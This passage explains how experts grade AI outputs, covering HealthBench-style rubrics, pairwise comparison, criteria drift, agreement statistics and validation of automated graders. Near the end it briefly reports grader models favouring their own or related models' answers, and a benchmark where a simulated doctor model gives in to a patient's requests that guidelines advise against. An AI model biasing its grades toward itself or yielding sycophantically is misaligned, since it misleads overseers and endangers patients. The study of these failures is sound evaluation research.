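When only one person grades each answer, nobody can separate the answer's faults from the grader's habits. But extra graders take a lot of professional time. GDPval used three outputs per model for each of 220 tasks and three graders per output, which comes to 1,980 comparisons per model, or about 2,000 hours.

Yang and colleagues generated 50 versions of each kind of output so that one unrepresentative draft could not distort the results. This spread the lawyers across more texts, which left little overlap between them. Two lawyers judged the same text 206 times with rubrics and only three times with comparisons, so the study provides little evidence on whether lawyers would agree about identical work.

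Organisers also need a rule for disagreements. Suppose two physicians pass the warfarin answer and a third notices the drug interaction. A majority vote passes the answer, and an average gives it a respectable score, although the third physician is right and could prove it with a reference book. A short discussion would probably change the other two grades. The organisers should still collect independent grades first, or a confident or senior colleague may decide the grade before anyone has looked carefully.

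In rubric-based projects, specialists can settle many disputes before grading begins. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* assigned this task to two reviewers who had not written the criteria, while three other clinicians checked the evidence behind the criteria. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests how AI systems summarise clinical evidence, physicians mark each criterion "keep", "edit", "delete" or "unsure". They settle differences in writing before the organisers freeze the rubric. This saves effort because one criterion may later apply to answers from dozens of models.

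### How a rubric becomes a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses the format on a large scale. According to *Medmarks* (2026), it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians from 60 countries. A language model generated most of the conversations from situations physicians listed. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that others came from people trying to make models fail.

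Most criteria are specific to one conversation and were written by physicians. Another 34 are *consensus criteria*, which several physicians validated. These apply across many conversations and cover critical behaviour such as sending a patient to emergency care. In the part of HealthBench that *Does the Citation Matter?* used, a typical conversation had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria described content to avoid. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives a real example, in which an emergency physician asks about a rise in cardiac arrests on her unit. A response loses points if it claims that the drug vasopressin should replace epinephrine.

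Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the grader only decides whether the response meets it. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the formula:

score = (points for all criteria met, including negative ones) / (total positive points available)

The benchmark then averages the scores, counting each conversation equally no matter how many criteria it has. The invented rubric below, for the warfarin question, is applied to three answers: the chatbot's original answer, one that is careful but incomplete, and one that opens by calling the antibiotic safe and then gives all the right warnings.

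| Criterion | Points | Original | Careful | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the antibiotic and warfarin together can cause bleeding | +10 | no | yes | yes |
| Tells her to call her doctor before the first tablet | +7 | no | yes | yes |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +5 | no | no | yes |
| Uses language a patient can follow | +3 | yes | yes | yes |
| States that the antibiotic is safe with warfarin | −8 | yes | no | yes |
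| **Score** | | −5/25 = −0.20 | 20/25 = 0.80 | 17/25 = 0.68 |

Because of the negative criterion, a false statement scores lower than an omission. If the chatbot had left out the interaction without calling the antibiotic fine, it would have scored 3/25, or 0.12. But the formula also allows good points to offset bad ones. The contradictory answer gets 0.68, although a woman who read only its first line might take the tablets. Even the maximum penalty of 10 points would leave it at 0.60. *EvidenceAgentBench* uses a similar formula but raises any negative score to zero, so the original answer would score no lower than a blank one.

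The wording of the criteria matters as much as the points. Chen and colleagues required each criterion to test one thing, to have a yes-or-no answer, and to make sense without outside material. If one criterion required the chatbot to warn of bleeding *and* tell the woman to call her doctor, graders would have to invent a rule for answers that did only one. *PRBench* (2025), which covers law and finance, has similar rules. An independent expert also marks "agree" or "disagree" beside every criterion in the finished rubric. One of its criteria penalises a response for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code.

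This work is expensive. Chen and colleagues had three experts work on each question and paid each expert between $44 and $74 per question. They spent about $154,000 on 872 questions, though the finished benchmark includes only 649. Once the rubric exists, however, someone else can apply it. On HealthBench, a language model does the routine grading.

Chen and colleagues also checked their rubrics by scoring answers from a large, a medium and a small model of the same family. They flagged a rubric for repair if it clearly failed to rank the larger models higher, and legal experts approved the changes. This check should catch vague criteria. But the check relies on the larger model giving the better answer to each question, so it could also flag a rubric that correctly caught a large model's mistake.

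Rubrics can reward thoroughness more than a patient would. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that in OpenAI's early tests, physicians working without AI scored lowest on HealthBench, although physicians had written its criteria. OpenAI noted that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers. A doctor who says "Don't take it yet, it could make you bleed, call me" addresses the danger but loses five points for not listing the signs of bleeding. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor with 525 cases, adjusts scores for length.

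### Picking the better of two

Experts doing pairwise comparison don't need a list of criteria. For GDPval, professionals built 1,320 tasks from their own work, and each task went through an average of five human reviews. Specialists graded 220 of the tasks. They read the request and any reference files, sometimes as many as 17, before ranking the models' work against a human professional's.

A grader can therefore penalise a fault that nobody predicted, such as a spreadsheet that is correct but unusable. But the result is only relative. If two chatbots both miss the warfarin interaction, the physician still has to rank them and may choose the one that writes more clearly. Graders can likewise prefer a model's memo to a professional's even when no firm should send it.

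A grader's preference alone also doesn't show why they chose one output over another. In GDPval's first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. The overall win rate counts a preference for attractive slides the same as one for correct sums. To capture the reasons, Patwardhan and colleagues asked graders to justify their choices in writing, then sorted the justifications. The most common reason for preferring the human's work was that the model had not fully followed its instructions.

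### Rubrics and comparisons on the same legal work

Yang and colleagues tested both formats with the same group of 51 practising lawyers. Eleven worked at two large US law firms, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the other 40. They had a median of ten years' experience. The 30 tasks came from Harvey, a legal AI company, and included drafting counterarguments to a brief and revising a clause in a client's favour. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task.

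To see whether rubric scoring or pairwise comparison worked better, the researchers needed outputs whose quality ranking they already knew. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", with instructions that varied the depth, precision, completeness and nuance of the analysis. For each task, a lawyer saw one output from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

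The comparisons recovered the intended order much better than the rubric scores did. Lawyers preferred the higher-level output 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores ranked it higher 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, which is only slightly better than chance. The comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for a rubric score.

The difference looks even larger when the researchers pool everyone's judgments on each task and measure how closely the resulting order matches the intended one, on a scale from −1 (the reverse order) to 1 (a perfect match). Comparisons averaged 0.908 and rubrics 0.150. Pooling helps because each pair of levels received about 17 votes per task. If every lawyer independently chose correctly 67% of the time, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. A score of 0.908 is therefore weak evidence of how reliable any one lawyer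 is.

Pooling can't help if the rubric doesn't give better outputs more points. When Yang and colleagues compared scores on individual criteria, outputs from different quality levels received the same points about three-quarters of the time. Many of the criteria evidently covered things that both outputs contained or both lacked. A rubric written with these quality differences in mind might have separated the outputs better.

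Differences in length are a serious problem for the comparison result. The excellent outputs were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones, and always choosing the longer text would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time, far more often than the lawyers did.

The researchers therefore brought back 12 lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. They kept the excellent output in each pair but replaced the weaker one with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The lawyers had preferred the excellent output in 70.3% of these pairs the first time, but now preferred it in 43.7%.

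A simple model separates the two influences. Let *L* be the advantage that goes with being longer and *Q* the advantage from everything else, both in percentage points:

- Before the change: 50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3
- After the change: 50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

Solving these gives *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0, so about two-thirds of the original advantage was associated with length. If the outputs had been equally long, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent one about 57% of the time. That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, although the figures come from different sets of judgments and length may have helped the rubric scores too. The share of the advantage not due to length could be anywhere from 6% to 57%. The model also assumes that the longer replacements were no better in other ways, though a longer legal memo may well contain more useful analysis.

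The intended order is open to question, since "excellent" means only that the instructions asked for excellent work. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience found the variation realistic, and GPT-5.4 chose the higher-level memo in about two-thirds of test pairs, but nobody established that each excellent memo was legally sounder. The study gives good evidence that comparisons are quicker and more sensitive to differences between texts, but much weaker evidence that lawyers who compare texts are responding to legal quality. A developer choosing between two versions of a product could reasonably use comparisons if the outputs are of similar length. A developer who wants to know how often a chatbot omits the warfarin warning needs a grading criterion for that warning.

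### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues found that people often can't say what a good answer looks like before they have read any, although rubrics depend on specialists being able to do so. They watched nine software developers write criteria for a simple task in which a model picked out well-known people and organisations from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for instance, at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they wanted to pass those in which most items were proper nouns.

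Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Their participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but had to start grading to find out what those criteria were. One developer twice failed an output they thought was acceptable, to be consistent with earlier grades.

These were developers working for up to 40 minutes on a task outside any profession, so specialists with settled professional standards might have changed their criteria less. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked five dietitians and five maths teachers to write criteria before and after reading three outputs. The specialists knew a lot in advance. Dietitians set limits for added sugar and minimum amounts of fibre before seeing any outputs. But the specialists also added more criteria after reading them. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling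 after an output recommended them to someone trying to lose weight.

Other changes to the criteria depended more on what the models happened to produce. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before reading the outputs, but an average of 4.2 each afterwards. When one output began by saying that a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian added a criterion that answers should say so "right away". Szymanski and colleagues ask whether such changes are real refinement or overfitting, meaning that the criteria fit the particular outputs the specialists saw.

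Both probably happen, with different consequences. A dietitian who adds a criterion to rule out a harmful diet has remembered something she already believed, and she would defend the criterion to someone who had never seen the output. A physician who decides that a bleeding warning is optional after reading fifty answers without one has lowered her standard to match the system she is supposed to be testing.

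A rubric written entirely in advance avoids the second problem but can't penalise errors its writers didn't anticipate. If the chatbot invents a dose of vitamin K to take with the antibiotic, it loses no points under the warfarin rubric above. If a rubric keeps changing, a score from March can't be fairly compared with one from June. Teachers face this problem when they revise a marking scheme halfway through a pile of essays, and the fair solution is to re-mark the earlier ones.

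The most defensible procedure is to have specialists draft criteria from the task alone, revise them after reading outputs from several different systems, and then freeze them. The organisers should test the frozen rubric on outputs not used in the revision. They should also record why each criterion changed, so that others can tell if a standard has become more lenient.

Even then, the rubric will go out of date, because a new model can make new kinds of mistakes, and specialists have to come back to look for them. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) followed a team building a chatbot that relied less on experts. Experts revised the criteria after seeing the chatbot's answers and still ranked some outputs, but developers also contributed their own judgments. The developers had worked closely with the experts and believed they knew roughly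 how the experts would apply the criteria. They may have been right about the existing criteria, but they were less likely to notice when an answer showed that a new one was needed.

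## How is agreement measured, and what do the numbers mean?

After finalising a rubric and hiring graders, organisers usually check whether the graders apply it the same way. The simplest check is *percent agreement*, the number of answers on which two graders match divided by the number both graded. If two physicians mark the same 200 chatbot answers "pass" or "fail" and match on 180, their percent agreement is 180/200, or 0.90.

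Some of those matches would occur even if neither physician read the answers. If each passed nine answers in ten at random, they would both pass 81% of the answers (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would match 82% of the time. Statisticians have several ways to correct for chance, and these can give very different results for the same grades.

### Correcting for chance

The best-known correction is *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960:

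κ = (O − E) / (1 − E)

O is the observed agreement, and E is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each grade. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Kappa depends heavily on the mix of good and bad answers. Suppose the two physicians grade two batches of 200 answers. Each physician passes 90% of the first batch and half of the second, and they agree on 180 answers in each batch.

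| | Mostly good batch | Mixed batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 170 | 90 |
| Both fail | 10 | 90 |
| Only physician A passes | 10 | 10 |
| Only physician B passes | 10 | 10 |
| **Percent agreement** | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| **PABAK** | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Gwet's AC1** | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The steps for kappa are:

- Mostly good batch: E = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08/0.18 = 0.44.
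- Mixed batch: E = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so κ = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40/0.50 = 0.80.

*PABAK*, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, fixes E at 0.5 for any pass-or-fail grade. The formula then reduces to 2O − 1, which is 0.80 for both batches.

*AC1*, from the statistician Kilem Gwet, uses the same formula as kappa but sets E to 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of answers the two graders pass. Gwet reasoned that graders guess only on answers they find hard, and he treated lopsided grades as a sign that few answers were hard. Lopsided grades therefore raise AC1, although they lower kappa. For the mostly good batch, E is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88.

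No single figure here is the correct measure of agreement, because they suit different questions. In the mostly good batch, each physician failed 20 answers, but they agreed on only 10 of them. When one physician failed an answer, the other also failed it 50% of the time, compared with 90% in the mixed batch. This low overlap should concern a developer who relies on physicians to find dangerous answers, and PABAK would not show it.

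But a developer who wants to know how often a second physician would disagree can ignore kappa, since the answer is 10% for both batches. Kappa can also mislead when developers compare two versions of a chatbot. Physicians pass more answers from the better version, so kappa may fall even though the physicians agree just as often. Publishing the four counts at the top of the table would let readers calculate whichever figure they need.

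### The same effect in published grades

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had five language models fill gaps in German medical exam questions. Two of the models were a small and a large version of Google's Gemma 3. Ten physicians then marked the answers to 200 questions as correct or incorrect.

| Whose answers the physicians marked | Percent agreement | Kappa | PABAK |
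|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (small) | 89.1% | 0.618 | 0.783 |
| Gemma 3 27B (large) | 82.9% | 0.656 | 0.659 |

The physicians agreed more often on the small model's answers than on the large model's, but kappa was lower because chance agreement was higher. Most of the small model's answers were plainly wrong, and the majority verdict accepted only 13.6% of them. Chance agreement, calculated from observed agreement (O) and kappa (κ) as (O − κ) / (1 − κ), was about 71% for the small model and 50% for the large one. Kappa and PABAK rank the two sets of grades in opposite orders of reliability.

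In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to break Italian tax-court judgments into separate legal issues and summarise each one. Two experts with doctorates in tax law scored 28 of the summaries for form, from 1 to 5. They gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point. AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered scales, was 0.98, but kappa was −0.11.

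The individual scores can be reconstructed from the experts' averages, 4.86 and 4.93. One expert gave four summaries a 4, the other gave two different summaries a 4, and every other score was a 5. They therefore agreed on 22 of the 28 summaries, or 0.786. Chance agreement is (24/28 × 26/28) + (4/28 × 2/28) = 0.806, slightly higher than the observed agreement, so kappa is negative, at −0.11.

AC2 is high partly because it gives partial credit for near misses. With the weights Piccioli and colleagues chose, a gap of one point on a five-point scale counts as only a sixteenth of the largest possible disagreement. Giving kappa the same partial credit leaves it at −0.11, because every score was a 4 or a 5 and the credit therefore shrinks observed and expected disagreement in the same proportion. AC2 is also high because, like AC1, it assumes little chance agreement when nearly all the scores are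 the same. Piccioli and colleagues prefer it because it stays stable in that situation, and they call the low kappa a textbook paradox. That seems a fair defence of the experts, who clearly agreed that the summaries were well written. But the negative kappa also reflects the fact that they never agreed on which summaries fell short. Because all 28 summaries were nearly perfect, the study can't show whether two lawyers would recognise the same bad one.

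### Scales, missing grades and larger panels

Ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same as one between 1 and 5. *Weighted kappa* gives partial credit for close ratings, usually with a penalty that grows with the square of the gap, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap.

*Krippendorff's alpha* works for any number of graders, even if some of them skipped some answers:

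α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is the average difference between grades that different people gave the same answer. The expected disagreement is the average difference between any two grades in the whole set. For the physicians' mostly good batch, these are 0.10 and 0.18, which gives an alpha of 0.45. Alpha for the mixed batch is 0.80, so alpha is about as sensitive to lopsided grades as kappa is.

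Researchers choose how to measure the difference between two ratings when they calculate alpha. Philipp and colleagues also asked their physicians how hard each question was, scored the replies as 0 (easy), 1 (medium) or 2 (hard), and squared the differences between ratings. Alpha was only 0.208 for difficulty, compared with 0.598 for the same panel's judgments of whether answers were correct, so a panel's reliability can differ from task to task.

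The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, as far as the graders' scores reveal them:

ICC for one grader = A / (A + G + R)

A is the variance between answers, G is the variance between graders (some are stricter than others), and R is whatever remains, such as one physician's particular dislike of one answer. If several people grade each answer and the organisers average their scores, the unwanted part shrinks:

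ICC for the average of *k* graders = A / (A + (G + R)/*k*)

Researchers should state which of the two they report, because the averaged figure is higher. They should also say whether they included G. Suppose one lawyer always gives two points fewer than another. Both rank the memos identically, so an ICC without G, which measures *consistency*, is 1. Including G lowers the ICC because it then measures *absolute agreement*. Researchers should use this version if a memo needs seven points to pass.

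An ordinary correlation also doesn't show whether one expert grades more strictly than another. For *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark drawn from 340 Swiss law exams, three legal experts scored 50 answers from 0 to 10. The average correlation between two experts was 0.70, but the average weighted kappa was 0.49. Two experts' scores for the same answer differed by an average of 1.95 points. The experts apparently had similar ideas about which answers were better but used the scale differently.

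| Kind of grades | Suitable statistics |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail, two graders | The four counts, with kappa and either PABAK or AC1 |
| An ordered scale, two graders | Weighted kappa or AC2 |
| Any scale, several graders, some grades missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Numerical scores that the organisers will average | ICC, stating the number of graders |

### What averaging buys

The two ICC formulas show how much an extra grader is worth. Call the single-grader ICC ρ and set the total variance to 1, so that A = ρ and G + R = 1 − ρ. Averaging *k* graders leaves A alone and divides the rest by *k*:

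reliability of the average = ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*) = *k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

This is the *Spearman–Brown formula*, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. For example, the three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues had a single-grader reliability of 0.269. With three graders, the formula gives (3 × 0.269) / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.807/1.538 = 0.525.

Averaging three graders' scores nearly doubles the reliability, but about half of the variation in the averages still doesn't come from differences between the answers. Five graders would raise the reliability to 0.65. Reaching 0.80 would take 11 psychiatrists and 0.90 would take 25, which few projects could afford. A better rubric or a narrower question might cost less than adding graders.

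The formula assumes that the graders' errors are independent. If all three psychiatrists learned the same mistaken rule, averaging their scores wouldn't remove the mistake. The rule would also make their scores rise and fall together, and the ICC would include this shared variation in A, so a shared error can make a panel appear more reliable.

### Agreement without accuracy

None of these formulas uses the correct verdict, so two graders can agree perfectly and still often be wrong. Suppose two physicians grade 200 answers by tone alone, passing the 100 that sound like a doctor and failing the rest. They match every time, so percent agreement, kappa, PABAK, AC1 and alpha are all 1. If tone is unrelated to accuracy in this batch, about half of their verdicts are wrong.

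We can learn more about accuracy from disagreement than from agreement. If an answer is either acceptable or unacceptable, one of two physicians who disagree about it must be wrong. In the worked example, they disagree on 20 answers, so at least 20 of their 400 verdicts (5%) are wrong. They could also both be wrong on all 180 answers where they agree, so 90% agreement is compatible with an error rate anywhere from 5% to 95%.

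### Where the labels come from

Papers often translate kappa into words such as "moderate" or "substantial". The usual scale comes from a 1977 article by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who needed labels for an example about neurologists diagnosing multiple sclerosis:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
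| 0.81–1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch called the divisions in their agreement scale "clearly arbitrary". On that scale, the physicians in the worked example show moderate agreement on one batch and substantial agreement on the other, although they disagreed equally often in both.

Other fields use different cutoffs. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites the field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. Those trials rated kappas of 0.60 to 0.79 "very good" and the 0.28 for major depression "questionable", while Landis and Koch's scale rates 0.28 "fair". Fan and colleagues describe their weighted kappa of 0.49 as "substantial", one grade higher than the usual scale would rate it.

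How reliable grades need to be depends on what they are for. A reliability of 0.5 may be enough to compare two chatbots over 5,000 conversations, because most random errors cancel out, but it is too low if one physician's grade decides whether a particular answer reaches a patient. Because no single cut-off suits every task, researchers tend to validate automated graders by comparing them with people grading the same answers.

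### People as the yardstick

HealthBench's automated grader is GPT-4.1. Borgohain and Mariathas report that its agreement with physicians, measured by *macro F1*, was 0.709, and that this was roughly as good as physicians' agreement with each other.

To calculate macro F1, researchers treat a physician's verdicts as correct and work out one F1 score for criteria marked "met" and another for those marked "not met":

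F1 = 2 × (verdicts both gave) / (2 × (verdicts both gave) + (verdicts only one of them gave))

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for passes and fails. In the worked example's mostly good batch, F1 is 340/360 = 0.94 for passes and 20/40 = 0.50 for fails, so macro F1 is 0.72. Rare failures count as much as common passes, which is why *ClinConsensus* (2026) and *LiveMedBench* (2026), two other medical benchmarks, adopt HealthBench's measure.

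*MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, shows how a high agreement rate can mislead. The researchers compared automated graders with physicians' verdicts on HealthBench criteria. A dummy grader that marked every criterion "met" agreed with the physicians 85.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the model the researchers eventually chose. The dummy found none of the unmet criteria, while the chosen model found 67.9%. GPT-5 found 81.9%, but agreed with the physicians only 71.8% of the time overall because it also marked many criteria "unmet" that they had marked "met". A developer looking for missing warnings might reasonably prefer GPT-5.

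Graders who agree only by chance have a macro F1 of about 0.5, although the score looks like a percentage of correct verdicts. When two graders pass the same share of answers, macro F1 equals (1 + kappa)/2. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, reports a kappa of 0.512 and a macro F1 of 0.756 between its two physicians, which matches this formula. HealthBench's macro F1 of 0.709 would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42 if the grader and the physicians accepted similar shares of criteria.

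The physicians' own score also varies, so whether a grader "matches physicians" can depend on which conversations the researchers pick. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested a newer grader, Gemma-4-31B, on 29,511 of HealthBench's physician-graded cases, and it scored 0.698 against 0.672 for the physicians. *JHealthBench-L* found the reverse on a subset of 52 conversations, where automated graders scored about 0.67 and physicians scored 0.728.

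GDPval uses a simpler measure. It scores each grader's preference as 1 for the model's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and agreement is 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores. Patwardhan and colleagues found 65.7% agreement between their automated grader and experts, compared with 70.8% between experts.

The measure doesn't correct for chance agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues say that kappa and alpha apply less directly to ordered scores like these, although alpha and weighted kappa can both handle them. If the experts' preferences split evenly and there were no ties, a coin toss would agree with them half the time. On that assumption, experts get 42% of the way from chance to perfect agreement and the automated grader gets 31%, so the five-point gap in raw agreement means the grader has a quarter less agreement beyond chance than the experts. Patwardhan and colleagues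 recommend expert grading and don't consider the automated version a full substitute.

The gap was wider in a study of two specialist fields. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two answers to each of 25 questions in their field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs of answers.

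| Field | Experts with each other | GPT-4 with experts | GPT-4 told to act as an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietetics | 75% | 64% | 68% |
| Mental health | 72% | 60% | 64% |

The reasons experts and GPT-4 gave for their choices help explain the gap. One psychologist called an answer "Like harmful, bad" because it gave a probable diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and praised how closely an answer followed the question. It also tended to equate clarity with detail, whereas the psychologists worried that too much information could overwhelm a client. When the researchers told GPT-4 to act as a psychologist, its agreement with the psychologists about clarity fell from 70% to 40%. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer graders probably know more dietetics, but the study is still a reason not to assume that a grader validated on general questions will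 work in a specialist field.

### Making the comparison fair

Many studies measure an automated grader's agreement with the experts' consensus, then compare it with the agreement between two individual experts. This comparison favors the grader, because a consensus is less erratic than one expert's judgment. *JHealthBench-L* uses this kind of comparison to choose its grader.

Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine. The average kappa was 0.709, compared with 0.612 between pairs of physicians. The best automated grader, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.694 against the consensus of all ten. The fairer comparison is with 0.709, which puts the grader about level with a physician. Comparing it with 0.612 would have made it look better than one.

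*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* also compares each of three physicians with a reference from the other two. It accepts the automated grader if the grader's macro F1 reaches the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its margin of error includes the physicians' average. The second condition is too easy to meet with little data, since a smaller sample gives a wider margin of error.

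Fan and colleagues tested whether an automated grader could replace a legal expert. The grader takes the lowest score from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B. For each of the 50 exam answers, they held out one expert's score and checked whether that score or the automated grader's was closer to the average of the other two experts' scores. The automated grader was closer on 36, 34 and 37 answers, depending on which expert they held out. They concluded that it was a "statistically justified replacement" for this kind of question.

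When experts disagree a lot, a useless grader that gives every answer the same middling score can beat them on this test. Let A be the variance between answers and N the variance of each expert's own errors. On average, the held-out expert's squared distance from the average of the other two is N + N/2, and the useless grader's is A + N/2. The useless grader is therefore closer whenever A is smaller than N, that is, when single-expert reliability is below 0.5. The psychiatrists' reliability was 0.269, so the useless grader would beat all three of them.

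Reliability in the law study was close to this borderline, if the weighted kappa of 0.49 is a fair guide. A grader that ignored the answers would have roughly tied with the experts, but the real one won about 70% of the time, so it must have been responding to the quality of the answers. Still, 50 answers and three experts are a small basis for trusting it to grade thousands of answers.

In *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) examined where an automated grader goes wrong. Two clinicians and GPT-4o scored 100 responses about cancer treatments on a scale from 1 to 5. Some responses compared two treatments directly, and others recommended a treatment for a patient.

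| Average gap between GPT-4o and the clinicians' average score | Comparing treatments | Recommending treatment |
|---|---|---|
| When the clinicians agreed | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| When the clinicians disagreed | 1.82 | 1.32 |

Fan and colleagues likewise saw the largest gaps on answers that divided their experts. This is partly reassuring, because it suggests that automated graders have trouble mostly with answers that people also find hard to grade. But part of the pattern comes from averaging the experts' scores. If one clinician gives a 1 and the other a 5, the average is 3, so a grader that gives the same score as either clinician is two points off.

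It helps to have two clinicians grade a sample and to look separately at the answers on which they disagree. If GPT-4o's scores for those answers are close to either clinician's, they match one side of a real disagreement between experts. Scores that are close to neither may simply mean that GPT-4o misinterpreted the answer.

### Does matching the experts justify replacing them?

There are good reasons to think that an automated grader makes different kinds of mistakes from an expert, even if it passes a fair test and agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other. This weakens the case for replacing experts with the grader.

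Different physicians miss different things, so a panel can correct some of its members' mistakes. An automated grader that lacks information about the interaction between warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole will miss it in every conversation, and rerunning the grader won't help much. Thede and colleagues had seven automated graders score the same responses five times each, and the scores hardly varied. Repeated scoring of this kind gives excellent reliability but doesn't correct systematic errors.

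Combining different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Philipp and colleagues searched for the best combination of their automated graders and chose a vote among five models. Kappa rose from 0.6936 for Gemini 3 Flash alone to 0.6947 for the vote, a negligible gain. The other four models were weaker, which may be part of the reason, but a vote should have helped more if the models' mistakes were independent.

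A grading model may also make the same mistakes as the system it grades. A model that wrongly treats the antibiotic as safe could write the dangerous warfarin answer and then pass it. Philipp and colleagues measured this by comparing each model's marks for its own answers with unrelated models' marks for the same answers. Four of the five models accepted their own answers more often, by 8 to 16 percentage points, even though they were given a reference answer. The exception, Qwen3-4B, accepted its own answers 4 points less often. In five of six comparisons between related models, the grader also accepted its relative's answers more often, by 4 to 12 points.

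Patwardhan and colleagues found a similar pattern in GDPval, where their GPT-5-based grader agreed less with experts about the work of capable OpenAI models. A bias of this size could easily reverse the ranking of two closely matched systems, and an overall agreement figure wouldn't reveal it. Fan and colleagues took the lowest of three models' scores partly to limit this bias. Benchmark designers can also use graders from a different model family than the systems they compare, though this won't remove errors that all the families share.

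Even graders that agree similarly well with physicians can differ in strictness. *MeditronFO* reports that, on HealthBench's consensus criteria, its grader scored one OpenAI model 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's grader had. The paper therefore compares models only when the same grader scored them. A developer who changed graders between two releases could mistake a drop like this for a decline in safety.

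Experts can also recognise when a question is beyond them. The German study let graders abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of the answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of those to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the automated graders that came closest to the physicians, never abstained. Philipp and colleagues left abstentions out of the agreement figures, so the figures don't measure whether a physician knows when to leave a hard question to a cardiologist.

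## How far do specialists agree, and why do they differ?

Developers judge automated graders against how closely specialists agree with each other. In published studies, that agreement ranges from nearly perfect to barely better than chance, sometimes within one profession, and it seems to depend more on the task than on the field.

### From near-perfect agreement to almost none

Two emergency physicians agreed almost perfectly on whether a chatbot had given in to a simulated patient. In *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one language model played a patient and pressed another, playing a doctor, for something that guidelines advise against. The patient wanted opioids for a simple backache, antibiotics for viral sinusitis or a CT scan for a migraine. The physicians independently read 95 of the conversations. Their kappa for whether the "doctor" had agreed to the request was 0.936,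 which means they differed on about three.

They differed slightly more about refusals. One physician called 47 refusals appropriate and the other 42. Judging by the published figures, all five disagreements were over refusals that only the first physician considered appropriate. The stricter physician also put 10.5% of the conversations in a category for dodging the request, compared with 5.3% for the other. Anyone can see from the transcript whether the doctor ordered the scan, but deciding whether a vague reply counts as a proper refusal requires a standard, and the two physicians' standards differed slightly.

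Agreement also varies with the kind of case. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, physicians agreed with each other 88% of the time on emergency-room cases but only 67% on a set of landmark diagnostic cases.

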